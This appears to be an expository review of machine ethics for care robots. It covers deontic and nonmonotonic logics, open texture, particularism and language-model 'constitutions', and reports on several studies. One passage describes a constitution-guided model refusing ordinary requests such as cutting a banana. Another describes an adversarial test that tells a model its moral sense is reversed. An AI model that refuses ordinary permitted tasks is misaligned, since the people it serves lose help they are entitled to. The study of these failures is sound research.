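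One version of the robot discarded every push that it predicted would put the cube somewhere illegal. It obeyed the law in 64.7% of runs, about six times as often as a version that ignored the rules. When the simulator supplied the cube's true positions instead, the same planner with the same rules obeyed the law in 93% of runs. Waldner and colleagues attributed the remaining failures to the limits of the simulated set-up.

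The errors were large relative to the grid squares. The predicted position was off by 3.1 cm on average, while a cube centered in a square has only about 2.2 cm of clearance on each side. One error in ten was above 6.7 cm, and one in a hundred was above 19 cm, which is more than the width of a square.

With a 4 cm safety margin around the area that the cube was taken to occupy, the robot obeyed the law much more often, in 88.7% of runs. It also finished its task more often, because breaking the law turned the sign red and stopped the robot. The margin was still too small to cover an error of 19 cm.

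Wrong positions also created duties that should not have existed. One rule required the robot to move the cube out of the centre if it got in. This duty arose 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre, so there was no violation to repair. A care robot with the same fault might keep apologising to residents it had not disturbed. Missing a real violation would be worse, because the robot would do nothing to repair it.

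The logic itself worked well. In a second experiment, partway through each run, a new rule required the robot to return the cube to its starting square, and the sign reverted to white. The cube was in the centre at that point in 152 of the 400 runs, mostly because it had entered while the sign was green. The robot moved it out by the next step in 114 of those runs. Deriving what the rules required took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds to plan each action.

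### One rule measured in four ways

The rule "Keep the cube out of the centre" could apply to the whole cube or only to its midpoint, and to the entire path of a push or only to where the cube comes to rest. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under each reading, for this rule alone. The table includes a third version of the robot, which could break the rule if doing so brought the cube more than 6.7 cm closer to its goal per violation.

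| What must stay out of the centre | Ignores the rules | Weighs violations against progress | Discards illegal pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole cube, along the whole path | 11.3% | 44.8% | 65.5% |
| the whole cube, at rest | 13.0% | 49.7% | 83.3% |
| its midpoint, along the whole path | 13.8% | 55.7% | 94.8% |
| its midpoint, at rest | 35.2% | 68.0% | 97.8% |

The robot that discards illegal pushes behaves identically in every row, but its score varies by 32.3 percentage points. A manufacturer could therefore report 97.8% compliance where a stricter inspector would find 65.5%. The figures do not show how a robot built around a looser reading would behave. It might push the cube closer to the centre and break even that reading more often.

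### Which errors would remain in any logic

The run with true positions used the same logic and rules, so the 28.3-point gap between 64.7% and 93% comes from wrong positions and predictions. Waldner and colleagues did not test a classical version, but there is little reason to expect it to handle these errors better or worse. Given the false atom that a push will leave the cube in a legal square, either logic would permit the push. A nonmonotonic logic can withdraw that conclusion when a correct reading arrives, and a classical robot can do the same by replacing its old reading with the new one, but by then the arm has moved the cube.

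The 68 false repair duties would also remain, because any logic with a rule for leaving the centre will apply it when the robot believes the cube is there. The disagreement over what counts as entering would remain too, since people have to settle it before anyone can write the atom. The choice of logic matters more for the green sign, which creates an exception to the ban, but the designers know about that exception and could compile it into a classical rule.

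### Acting on doubtful facts

Better sensors would reduce these errors, but a robot also needs to act sensibly while it is unsure. Bacchus and colleagues extend the situation calculus with degrees of belief. If a sensor reports that a wall is 3.1 metres away, the robot raises its degree of belief that the wall is about that far away, instead of adding the distance as a fact. Further readings can raise it more.

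A rule then needs a level of confidence at which it applies. Suppose the designers judge that exposing an undressed resident is 20 times as bad as refusing a dressed one. If p is the probability that Maria is dressed, opening the curtains has an expected harm of 20(1 − p) and refusing has an expected harm of p. Opening is better when p is greater than 20/21, or about 95%. The number 20 is a moral judgement that the curtain rule does not include.

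The robot can also look again before it acts. In *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026), a robot moves only when its scans provide enough evidence that the space it is about to occupy is free. If the evidence is too weak, it takes another scan, and after 32 scans in one place it stops rather than make an unverified move.

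This is a good default when a robot is driving down a corridor, but not when it sees Maria on the floor and cannot tell whether she is conscious.

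## Situations the rule writers did not foresee

A robot can detect exactly what is happening in a room and still have no suitable rule for it. In the following cases from Maria's nursing home, the robot's sensors all work.

### Gaps, misfires and unsettled terms

Maria's grandson faints while visiting her. The robot's rule about falls covers only residents:

∀x ((Resident(x) ∧ OnFloor(x)) → Ought(r, callNurse(x)))

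The grandson, g, is on the floor but isn't a resident, so the robot can prove neither Ought(r, callNurse(g)) nor its negation and must use its default. A program with negation as failure would conclude that it has no duty to him, which is more definite but wrong.

In a situation the rule writers did not foresee, a rule can misfire, meaning that it applies by its wording but should not. Suppose a robot has to wake any resident who is still asleep at eight, so that nobody misses breakfast. Maria's husband died in the night, and she fell asleep at half past seven. The robot proves that it ought to wake her, and because classical logic is monotonic, adding the fact of the death cannot remove that conclusion. A robot using nonmonotonic logic could withdraw it, but only if somebody had written that a bereavement counts against waking people.

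The meaning of a term in a rule may also not settle whether it applies to a new case. Suppose Maria's daughter gives her a smart speaker that plays a recording of Maria's voice at seven every morning, asking for the curtains to be opened. It is unclear whether this counts as Maria asking. Asks(m) ∨ ¬Asks(m) is a theorem of classical logic, so the robot can prove that she either has or hasn't asked, but the rule base doesn't determine which. In practice the outcome depends on the speech recogniser, which recognises her voice and supplies Asks(m), so the robot opens the curtains. A logic with a third truth value could mark the statement as undetermined, but somebody would still have to decide what the robot does in that case.

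Changing the logic doesn't help, because in any logic the same premises lead to the same conclusions. If the robot has the same premises on two mornings, but should wake Maria on one and let her sleep on the other, it will be wrong at least once. It needs a premise that distinguishes the two mornings and a rule that uses this premise. Someone who understands why the difference matters has to supply both.

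The robot can detect a gap if its prover can establish that there is no proof either way. It can't detect a misfire from the proof, which is valid and looks like any other. It also can't detect that a term was unsettled once the recogniser has recorded as a fact whether the term applies.

### Whether a finite set of rules could be enough

The designers could repair all three rules by extending the rule about falls to cover visitors, adding an exception for bereavement, and defining "asks". But more cases would turn up, and several philosophers have argued that this process could never end.

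With k true-or-false statements, a robot can describe 2ᵏ situations, and a finite table could list the best action for each. The table fails only if two situations fit the same description but call for different actions. For a robot of this kind, the dispute is therefore about whether any finite vocabulary can distinguish all the situations that call for different actions.

If a language can describe infinitely many situations, some moralities can't be written in it as a finite set of rules. One can list all the finite rule sets in the language, but Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that no list can contain every way of assigning "right" and "wrong" to infinitely many situations. This doesn't show that human morality is one of the moralities that can't be written this way.

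Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in *Verifiability* (1945). He asked what we would say about a creature that looked and behaved like a cat but grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. Our definition of "cat" doesn't settle this, because nobody had such a case in mind. Making a word more precise can reduce its vagueness but cannot remove its open texture, because we cannot provide for every possibility we haven't thought of.

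H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers an electric toy car. Hart pointed out that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are partly undecided. They wanted a quiet park, but they had not considered whether to give up some quiet for children who enjoy toy cars. The nursing home's rule has the same problem. Its writers wanted residents to control their own curtains, but never considered whether a recording set up by a daughter counts as control.

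Open texture does not rule out a finite set of rules, but it does mean that rule writers cannot settle every case in advance and be sure of settling it well. For example, the home could stipulate that only a live request counts. Hart accepted that people can fix a word's meaning this way, but objected that doing so blindly decides cases nobody has considered. The stipulation would settle the term but give the wrong result for a resident who has lost her speech and relies on recorded phrases, because she could never get her curtains opened.

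In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell made the stronger claim that however carefully someone wrote down a mature moral outlook as rules, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically would seem wrong. He predicted this but did not prove it. His main argument was against the assumption that a person who judges consistently must be following a formula. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, he argued that even someone who continues the series 2, 4, 6 relies on responses shared with other people, and that no formula guarantees the next step.

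If McDowell is right, consistent moral judgement doesn't require a set of rules, but such a set might still exist. The point about number series also applies to arithmetic, which computers do very well. And if the human brain is a finite system that computes its moral judgements, some finite program would reproduce them. But that assumption is very uncertain, and the program might just simulate a brain, without containing anything that a committee could read as a rule.

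Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argued that a fact can be a reason in one case and no reason at all in another. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), he gives the example that having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if you discover that they stole it from a library.

The example counts against the short principle that people should return what they borrow to the lender. But Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge replied in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that principles can include conditions, and "return what you borrow, unless the lender stole it" handles this case. Dancy can answer that the list of conditions may never end. That may be true, but a few examples cannot establish it, since each one also shows which condition to add.

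Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, use these ideas to argue against autonomous weapons. They count morality as codifiable only if universal rules could capture it and a person without moral education could apply those rules competently in any situation. They think this is probably impossible, and that a machine working from rules therefore cannot match human moral judgement. The argument is only as strong as the case that morality cannot be codified. It also sets a very high standard, since a care robot doesn't need a complete moral theory. Their second objection, that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, would apply even if its rules were perfect.

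### General principles as a reply

A finite rule doesn't have to list its cases. The rule for addition covers infinitely many sums, and a moral principle might be just as general. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, develop this reply by expressing Hooker and Kim's earlier tests in the notation of quantified modal logic. They begin with an action plan, C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a), which means that agent a regards the reasons C as justifying the action A. The plan passes the generalisation test if:

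◇ₐP(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

P means that something is physically possible, and ◇ₐ means that a can rationally believe it. So a must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt this plan while a's own reasons still applied and a acted on them.

For example, suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren whenever it would shorten the journey, even without an emergency. If all ambulances did this, other drivers would ignore sirens and the siren would no longer save time, so the plan fails the test. The same test would stop a care robot from pressing the emergency button to get Maria a glass of water sooner, even if nobody had written a rule about emergency buttons.

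Testing a plan against the principle requires observation. Judging the plan for the siren, for example, requires finding out how drivers would react. This approach is attractive, and it answers the objection that rules can cover only the cases their writers had in mind.

The three tests that Kim and colleagues propose would be difficult to use in a robot that acts on proofs. Passing each test is necessary for a plan to be permissible, but Kim and colleagues do not claim that these are the only tests. A robot could therefore prove that a plan is wrong because it fails a test, but not that a plan is permissible because it passes all three. Kim and colleagues also borrow the notation of modal logic without defining a deductive system, so a theorem prover would have no rules of inference to apply. Their utility principle compares an action with every alternative by quantifying over predicates,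 which requires second-order logic.

The tests also leave much to interpretation. Suppose a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows close behind. According to Kim and colleagues, braking respects everyone's autonomy because the driver can rationally believe that the car behind will avoid a collision, even if this is improbable. Not braking fails the test because the driver cannot rationally believe that the pedestrian will escape death or serious injury. Braking seems right, but the test lets the driver believe in one unlikely escape and not the other. Its verdict therefore depends on what it is "rational to believe", a phrase at least as open-textured as "vehicle".

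They respond to particularism in a footnote, pointing out that particularists accept that people use rules in moral reasoning, and that a rule-based theory doesn't have to fit every case to one pattern. This is fair, but it doesn't help a programmer choose which pattern to use.

### Keeping the robot to what the rules cover

Bringsjord and colleagues would use robots only where people can state a moral code, and they think it unfair to demand that their method work for every robot in every environment. This is a good reply to the philosophers, whose arguments concern morality as a whole. A motor on a curtain rail cannot lie to Maria, drop her or give her the wrong pills, so its designers can leave out most moral rules.

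Even a robot with a narrow task can work in complicated surroundings. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz argues that designers cannot imagine every use and setting of a robot. In one of his examples, a robot vacuum cleaner starts moving while a cat is sitting on it, and the cat sprains an ankle jumping off. In another, a safety feature makes a warehouse robot stop suddenly because a worker has come close, and the worker, who was about to dash past, runs into it.

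Limiting what a robot can physically do is more reliable than limiting the tasks it is assigned. A slow, light robot will do little damage even in a situation nobody foresaw, but it will also be less useful. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues that the more a robot can do, the more nuanced our notion of safety has to become.

Companies are building general-purpose robots, and some restrict their use by contract. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), a model that plans tasks for robots, forbids customers to use it for safety-critical work and lists healthcare as an example. A nursing home therefore could not use it to help with falls. The restriction works only if customers obey it, since the model can plan tasks in a hospital as well as in a kitchen.

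### Doing nothing, or asking someone

When a robot meets a case its rules don't cover, it can either do nothing or refer the case to a person. Scheutz describes a care robot whose patient wakes in excruciating pain and asks for medicine. The robot has to consult a remote supervisor before giving any, but the connection is down. It knows the medicine would be harmless, so it must either break its rule or let the patient suffer needlessly.

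Scheutz describes what happens when designers try to patch such a robot. First they forbid the harmful action, and the robot does nothing. Then they forbid doing nothing where that is also wrong. Eventually the robot reaches a situation in which everything is forbidden. The designers could then let it pick the action with the highest utility, but its measure of utility may not reflect how serious each wrong is.

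Inaction is still a sensible default in many situations. If the robot doesn't know whether a recording counts as a request, Maria can wait for her curtains. When her grandson is lying on the floor, calling a nurse is a much better default, because he could die without help and a needless call takes only a few minutes of a nurse's time. The designers can choose this default without foreseeing that a visitor might faint, but they have to compare the harm from a needless call with the harm from a missed one.

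Referral also requires the robot to notice that it needs help. A prover can report a gap but not a misfire. Robots that rely on vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, have trouble noticing even simple problems. The *Embodied AI Abstention Benchmark* contains 6,069 pairs of images and instructions in which the robot should not simply carry out the instruction, such as a request for a rubber duck when there is none. The best model abstained on only 39.0% of them. When an instruction could refer to several objects, models usually picked a plausible one instead of asking. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announces another benchmark, which includes a test of whether a model asks for human help when uncertain.

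### Changing the rules in use

People can also add rules as new situations come up. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, built SocialBot, a chat agent that accepts new rules in conversation. In their running example, a woman named Karli changes her mind about her medical information as she marries and has children.

The program records what each statement is about, when it applies, whether it makes something obligatory, optional or impermissible, and when Karli made it. It keeps the old statements and works out which one prevails whenever it needs to. For private information, it assumes that anything she hasn't permitted is forbidden. (For harmless acts like walking, designers can choose the opposite default.) A prohibition overrides a permission unless the permission came later and covers the same behaviour or a narrower part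 of it. This gives the following results:

| What Karli has told the agent | What it may share |
|---|---|
| First, not to share her medical records; later, that it may tell her husband her prescriptions | her prescriptions, with her husband only |
| First, that it must tell her children about her health conditions; later, not to share her medical records | nothing |
| That it may share her medical records, but not tell her husband her prescriptions (in either order) | everything except her prescriptions with her husband |
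| That it may share her medical records, but must not upset her husband (in either order) | anything that will not upset him |

The second row shows the risk in this approach. Karli may have meant to cut off her children, or she may have been thinking about strangers and forgotten her earlier instruction. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that inferring a person's beliefs from her words involves estimation.

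The reasoning is nonmonotonic because a new statement can remove an old permission. A robot using classical logic could behave the same way if a program outside the logic rebuilt its list of permissions every time Karli spoke.

Olson and colleagues wrote 1,536 dialogues to cover the possible combinations of conflicts, statements and questions, and SocialBot answered correctly in all of them. This is good evidence that the program applies its rules correctly. But the dialogues involved only one kind of action, sharing people's likes and dislikes. SocialBot also treats every obligation as a permission, so it would never tell Karli's children on its own initiative that she was ill. And it handles only one person's wishes at a time, so it could not help if Maria and her roommate disagreed about the curtains.

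Being able to revise the rules doesn't remove the need for foresight, because somebody has to notice a problem before they can fix it. The robot will probably wake Maria on the morning after her husband's death before anyone thinks to tell it not to. A new rule can also use only terms that the program can represent, so if the program has no predicate for bereavement, a programmer has to add one.

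### Rules in ordinary English

In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that nobody could simply give a robot Asimov's laws in English and tell it to obey them. When someone put the idea to roboticists in 2009, they replied, "how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind recall this reply in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), but they do write their rules in ordinary English. They put this "constitution" at the start of a vision-language model's prompt and ask the model whether an instruction violates it.

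They also use models to write the rules:

1. They start with a photograph of an ordinary home or office.
2. A model suggests a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes the change.
3. The model invents good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones.
4. A merging program goes through the rules and keeps a new one only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and it creates no ethical conflict.
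5. A model looks for a situation in which a rule goes wrong, amends the rule to handle it, and repeats the process.

The last step automates the search for exceptions that Townsend and colleagues leave to a group of people. For example, Asimov's first law seems to forbid a robot surgeon from cutting a patient open, so the model adds that the robot should minimise harm. A person still has to review the result, which can take a lot of work. After ten rounds of amendments, one set of 128 rules had grown to about 300,000 characters, the length of a short novel.

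Sermanet and colleagues tested the constitutions by comparing a model's judgements of instructions with people's. In an adversarial version of the test, they told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it still had to follow its constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with people, normal | Agreement, adversarial | Average |
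|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average in the last row. Under normal conditions, the huge constitution raised agreement by only about four points. Even this comparison favours it, because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question. The two-line "Good Person" constitution did slightly better. The model's general knowledge of right and wrong seems to account for most of the agreement, with detailed rules mattering mainly when that knowledge is unreliable, which is probably what McDowell would expect.

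Amending the rules didn't always help. Five rounds of amendments raised the average for one set of 32 rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

The constitutions can also block ordinary actions. In a live demonstration, the model would not allow someone to cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues attribute the banana refusal to a lack of common sense, but consider the egg a moral question on which people disagree. They conclude that no constitution can be perfect, and that a robot needs common sense to interpret one.

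### Wider coverage, weaker guarantees

A language model can respond to situations that its rules don't mention. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes the common-sense constraints of working around people as "innumerable", which is a good reason not to list them. Given a rule about helping residents who fall, a model would probably also call a nurse for Maria's grandson. It would probably let Maria sleep if it knew that her husband had died. A first-order prover cannot do either without another premise.

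But nobody can prove that the model will do these things. Under normal conditions, even with the longest constitution in the table, it disagreed with people in about one in eight judgements. Explicit rules don't solve this. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models instructions such as never to lift more than 20 kg, then asked them to point to objects in a picture that they could safely handle. The models broke their instructions in between 38.6% and 75% of cases. A prover with the rule ∀x (weight(x) > 20 → Forbidden(r, lift(x))) would always forbid lifting an object recorded as weighing 25 kg. But it would still need a source for that weight, and some of the models' errors may have come from misjudging the objects in the picture.

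These results are from September 2025. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that the newer model is significantly better at following safety instructions. They say that it stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and restarts the robot once the area is clear. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. It adds that a similar stopping feature in an earlier model is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

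Judgements by language models can also change for no good reason. *Refusals That Bend* (Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary changes to a scene could reverse 20.2% of 846 refusals by a robot planner with a written constitution. Monotonicity would be an advantage here. It makes a robot that uses monotonic logic wake a grieving woman, but it also prevents an irrelevant detail from undoing the robot's proof that an action is forbidden.

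*From Words to Safety* (2025) describes a system that turns spoken constraints into limits that a robot's low-level controller enforces while the robot moves. The controller can guarantee that the robot stays within these limits, but not that they match what the speaker meant. Turning vague instructions into precise limits remains an open problem.

Designers could also let a language model veto actions that the formal rules permit, but never approve actions that the rules forbid. The model could then stop the robot from waking Maria on the morning after her husband's death, and no mistake by the model could make the robot do something forbidden. But a veto cannot create a duty, so it could not make the robot get a nurse for her grandson. The model might also mistakenly stop the robot from cutting up a banana for her breakfast.

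## Logics that let conclusions be withdrawn, and what they cost

A veto can stop the robot from waking Maria, but it leaves the rule base unchanged, so the robot can still prove that it ought to wake her. Several researchers have argued that ethics needs a nonmonotonic logic, in which new facts can remove such a conclusion.

### The case for leaving classical logic

*Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (Ganascia, 2007) starts from a dispute between Immanuel Kant and the writer Benjamin Constant. Suppose you are hiding a friend in occupied France, and the Gestapo ask where he is. Kant held that you must tell the truth even then. Constant thought there are many moral principles and you should apply the one that best fits the situation. If "tell the truth" is a universal conditional, it requires you to reveal where your friend is, and no further fact can change that. Ganascia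 therefore treats moral rules as defaults, which allow exceptions. Lying can then be wrong in general but permitted in this case.

In a later chapter, *Non-monotonic Resolution of Conflicts for Ethical Reasoning*, Ganascia (2015) makes the stronger claim that ethical reasoning is "intrinsically non-monotonic". His example comes from a short story by John McCarthy, in which a household robot must never simulate love, in case children become attached to it. When a mother rejects her baby, the robot has to either nurture him or let him starve, and either choice breaks a requirement. Ganascia grants that ordinary deontic rules are enough while duties don't conflict. His reason for going beyond them is that when duties do conflict, the robot has to give up a conclusion that one of its rules supports.

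That doesn't quite follow. With the compiled curtain rule, the robot never proves the unwanted conclusion, so it has nothing to withdraw. The argument does show that designers can't combine short, general rules with both exceptions and classical logic.

Thomas Powers came to nonmonotonic logic through Kant's test, which allows you to act only on a maxim (a personal rule of action) that you could will everyone to follow. In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers (2005) considers a machine that would sort actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by checking whether their maxims are consistent. He worries that this check might rule out only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. For example, "I will lie when it suits me" becomes "Everyone lies when it suits them", which is not a contradiction. A contradiction appears only when one adds common-sense knowledge, such as the fact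 that nobody would then believe anyone, so lying would stop working.

Background rules like this normally hold, but not always, so the machine may have to withdraw a verdict that rests on them when it learns more. The maxims themselves also have unstated exceptions. Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, therefore uses nonmonotonic logic in one of his three readings of Kant's test. Of the other two, one uses plain deduction and the other something like belief revision. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, point out that Powers considered all three only in the abstract and implemented none.

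John Horty's argument is about duties that conflict and that nobody has reconciled. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, begin with two principles that seem harmless:

- Closure: if you ought to do X, and doing X entails doing Y, then you ought to do Y.
- Consistent agglomeration: if you ought to do X and ought to do Y, and the two are consistent, then you ought to do both.

They need both principles for ordinary reasoning. Smith's country requires her to join the military or perform alternative service, and her religion forbids her to join the military. Agglomeration combines the two duties, and closure then yields the right answer, that she ought to perform alternative service.

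But suppose you ought to meet Sam for a drink and also ought not to:

1. You ought to meet Sam.
2. You ought not to meet Sam.
3. You ought to meet Sam or throw him into a canal (from 1, by closure).
4. You ought to meet Sam or throw him into a canal, and not meet him (from 2 and 3, by agglomeration).
5. You ought to throw Sam into a canal (from 4, by closure).

Restricting agglomeration to consistent duties was meant to prevent this kind of result, but it fails. To fix this, Horty builds on van Fraassen's work on dilemmas and sorts the duties into consistent sets before drawing any conclusions. Smith's duties fit into one set, which entails alternative service. Sam's case produces two sets, one containing the duty to meet him and the other the duty not to, and neither entails throwing him into a canal.

 

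### A promise and a rescue

Nair and Horty's main example is simpler. You have promised to meet Emma for lunch, and on the way you find your friend Max drowning in a canal. Let P mean that you promised to meet Emma, D that Max is drowning, L that you meet Emma, and R that you rescue Max.

Horty represents such a case as a prioritised default theory. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, set out the definitions. The theory has three parts:

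- Ordinary premises, W: here P, D and ¬(L ∧ R), since you can't do both.
- Default rules: δ₁ is P → L, and δ₂ is D → R. In these rules the arrow means "is a reason for", so modus ponens does not apply to them.
- A ranking: δ₁ < δ₂, meaning that the rule about rescue has priority.

A scenario is any set of default rules that you might decide to act on. Relative to a given scenario, a rule is

- triggered, if its condition follows from W and the conclusions of the scenario's rules;
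- conflicted, if the negation of its conclusion follows from them;
- defeated, if some triggered rule ranks higher and its conclusion, together with W, entails the negation of this rule's conclusion;
- binding, if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is proper if it contains exactly the rules that are binding relative to it. With two rules there are four scenarios to check, and both rules are triggered in all of them:

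| Scenario | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no rules | none | δ₁ | δ₂ | no |
| δ₁ | δ₂ | δ₁ | none | no |
| δ₂ | δ₁ | δ₁ | δ₂ | yes |
| δ₁ and δ₂ | both | δ₁ | none | no |

Only the scenario with δ₂ is proper, so you ought to rescue Max. Without the premise D, δ₂ would not be triggered and the only proper scenario would contain δ₁, so you ought to meet Emma. Adding D therefore removes the conclusion that you ought to meet Emma, even though the definitions use only classical consequence.

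Max's danger outweighs the promise, but a reason can also fail without being outweighed. If Emma had released you from the promise, it would no longer count as a reason at all, even if no other reason competed with it. Philosophers call this undercutting. Horty's article *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) extends the theory to cover undercutting, and also lets a reasoner work out the ranking by default reasoning.

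### When nobody has ranked the rules

Without the ranking, no default is defeated, and the scenario containing only δ₁ and the scenario containing only δ₂ are both proper. The theory now supports two incompatible sets of conclusions.

Horty offers two ways to derive duties from the proper scenarios. On the conflict account, you ought to do whatever at least one proper scenario supports, so you ought to meet Emma and also ought to rescue Max. On the disjunctive account, you ought to do only what all of them support, so you ought to do one or the other. (Baum and colleagues' definition appears to swap the two accounts, though they go on to use the disjunctive one correctly.) The logic doesn't determine which account to use, and the choice resembles the dispute between van Fraassen and Brink about dilemmas.

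Because a robot still has to act, Baum and colleagues have theirs pick a proper scenario at random. A robot without a ranking would therefore leave Max in the canal about half the time.

Wright, in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, objects to leaving such questions open. Suppose one statute requires courts to punish killers, another forbids them to punish minors, and a minor has killed someone. Each statute leads to a different set of conclusions. "Sceptical" reasoning accepts only what the two sets share, which is that there is a killer who is a minor, so it doesn't tell the court whether to punish. Wright therefore prefers "credulous" reasoning, which adopts exactly one of the sets, and wants an authority to choose the set and justify the choice.

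### Defeasible deontic logic

The fallback operator for broken duties comes from a family of logics that handle exceptions more cautiously. Dennis and Perea del Olmo describe a fairly simple member of this family in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*. Its strict rules have no exceptions, as in "whales are mammals", while its defeasible rules usually hold, as in "mammals generally live on dry land". A superiority relation ranks some rules above others.

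For Emma and Max, let E mean that Max is in danger, and write ⇒ for a defeasible rule:

- s: D → E (strict)
- r₁: P ⇒ ○L
- r₂: E ⇒ ○R
- r₃: E ⇒ ○¬L
- r₁ < r₃

The designers have to write r₃ themselves, because the logic can't work out that a duty to rescue Max rules out lunch. To prove ○L, the program has to establish three things:

1. Some rule for ○L applies.
2. There is no strict proof of the opposite.
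3. Every rule for the opposite either does not apply or loses to a higher-ranked rule for ○L that does.

The "opposite" includes both ¬○L and ○¬L. Before you reach the canal, r₁ applies and r₃ does not, so the program proves that you ought to meet Emma. When D is added, the strict rule yields E. Then r₃ applies and outranks r₁, so the program no longer proves ○L and instead proves ○R and ○¬L.

If the designers leave out the ranking, r₁ and r₃ block each other and the program concludes nothing about lunch. It still proves that you ought to rescue Max, since no rule opposes that. The logic therefore gives a single cautious set of conclusions instead of the two bold sets that the default theory gave.

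One more kind of rule, the defeater, can block a conclusion but can't establish one. If "whales do not live on dry land" is a defeater, the program stops concluding that Charly the whale lives on land, but it doesn't conclude that he lives anywhere else.

### Testing it on patients and key workers

Dennis and Perea del Olmo implemented the logic in Prolog and tested it on two cases, one of which used Covid-19 guidance. In that case, Ms C. and Ms L. are both unvaccinated, but Ms C. is a key worker with a medical reason not to have the vaccine. The program concluded that both ought to wear masks and stay away from the pub, and that only Ms L. ought to get vaccinated and stay away from work.

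The other case was harder. Mrs A. is 88 and severely anaemic, possibly from stomach bleeding that could kill her, and she refuses further treatment. Anaemia can impair judgement, which casts doubt on her refusal. They tried three versions:

| What the program knew | What it said the doctor ought to do |
|---|---|
| she is anaemic | obtain consent, examine her, treat her, consult her next of kin |
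| she is anaemic and has refused | the same |
| she is anaemic, has refused, and has a living will | nothing |

The second result is puzzling. Under the published proof conditions, no defeasible rule can override a recorded fact, and her refusal is a recorded fact. The refusal should therefore have cancelled the duty to treat her, regardless of any doubts about her judgement.

In the third result, the rule about refusal is a defeater, so it removes the duty to treat Mrs A. without creating a duty to leave her alone. A robot that may do anything it cannot prove forbidden would still be allowed to treat her against her will.

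Dennis and Perea del Olmo found it easier to state exceptions separately, and could add one without changing the existing rules. But their logic had no good way to express that the doctor must obtain consent before the examination, or that the duty to examine depends on the patient's answer. It also didn't support reasoning from ends to means. No conclusion about vaccine passports could be derived from the premises that a government ought to enable international travel and that passports would do so.

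### Answer set programming

Answer set programming is the form of nonmonotonic reasoning with the most practical software. A program consists of rules such as "A if B and not C", where "not" is negation as failure. A solver then finds the answer sets, which are the minimal self-supporting sets of statements that satisfy all the rules. Emma and Max need two rules:

- meet ← promised, not rescue
- rescue ← drowning, not meet

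Given both facts, the program has two answer sets, one with lunch and one with the rescue. Designers can remove the first by adding a constraint that rejects any set in which Max is drowning and you don't rescue him. Too many constraints may leave no answer set, and the robot then has no verdict.

Ganascia used this method for the case of the friend in hiding. When he encoded both lying and murder as bad, the agent told the truth in half of the answer sets and lied in the other half. He had to add by hand that a lie is better than a murder, and he admits that nothing in the program justifies that preference. In his model of Kant, the agent always told the truth. In his model of Constant, the agent lied without any explicit comparison of lies with murders, but only because the ranking was built into a principle that people don't deserve the truth if telling them would lead to something worse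 than a lie.

### Learning the ranking from corrections

Baum and colleagues would rather have the robot learn its rules and their ranking. They imagine a delivery robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. It ought to wait if someone is on the bridge, and to rescue anyone who falls into the water. If it waits while someone drowns, a human judge tells it what it should have done and why. The robot adds the corresponding rule if it is missing, and ranks it above every rule it had acted on in that scenario.

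People find such corrections natural to give, but one correction can change more priorities than intended. If the robot was also acting on an unrelated rule about keeping quiet, rescue now outranks that rule too, although nobody compared the two. Corrections can also contradict each other, a problem Baum and colleagues leave for later work.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a first version in simulation, with a program in place of the human judge. The agent learned its reasons from the program's feedback and behaved as those reasons required. This is a useful demonstration, but the program was designed to judge consistently, and the simulated world contained only two kinds of duty.

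Dargasz also argues that an agent that has learned to put rescue first could justifiably push someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person. This seems doubtful, since the push would put a second person in danger of drowning. A ranking of rules doesn't account for how likely a rescue is to succeed or how many people it endangers.

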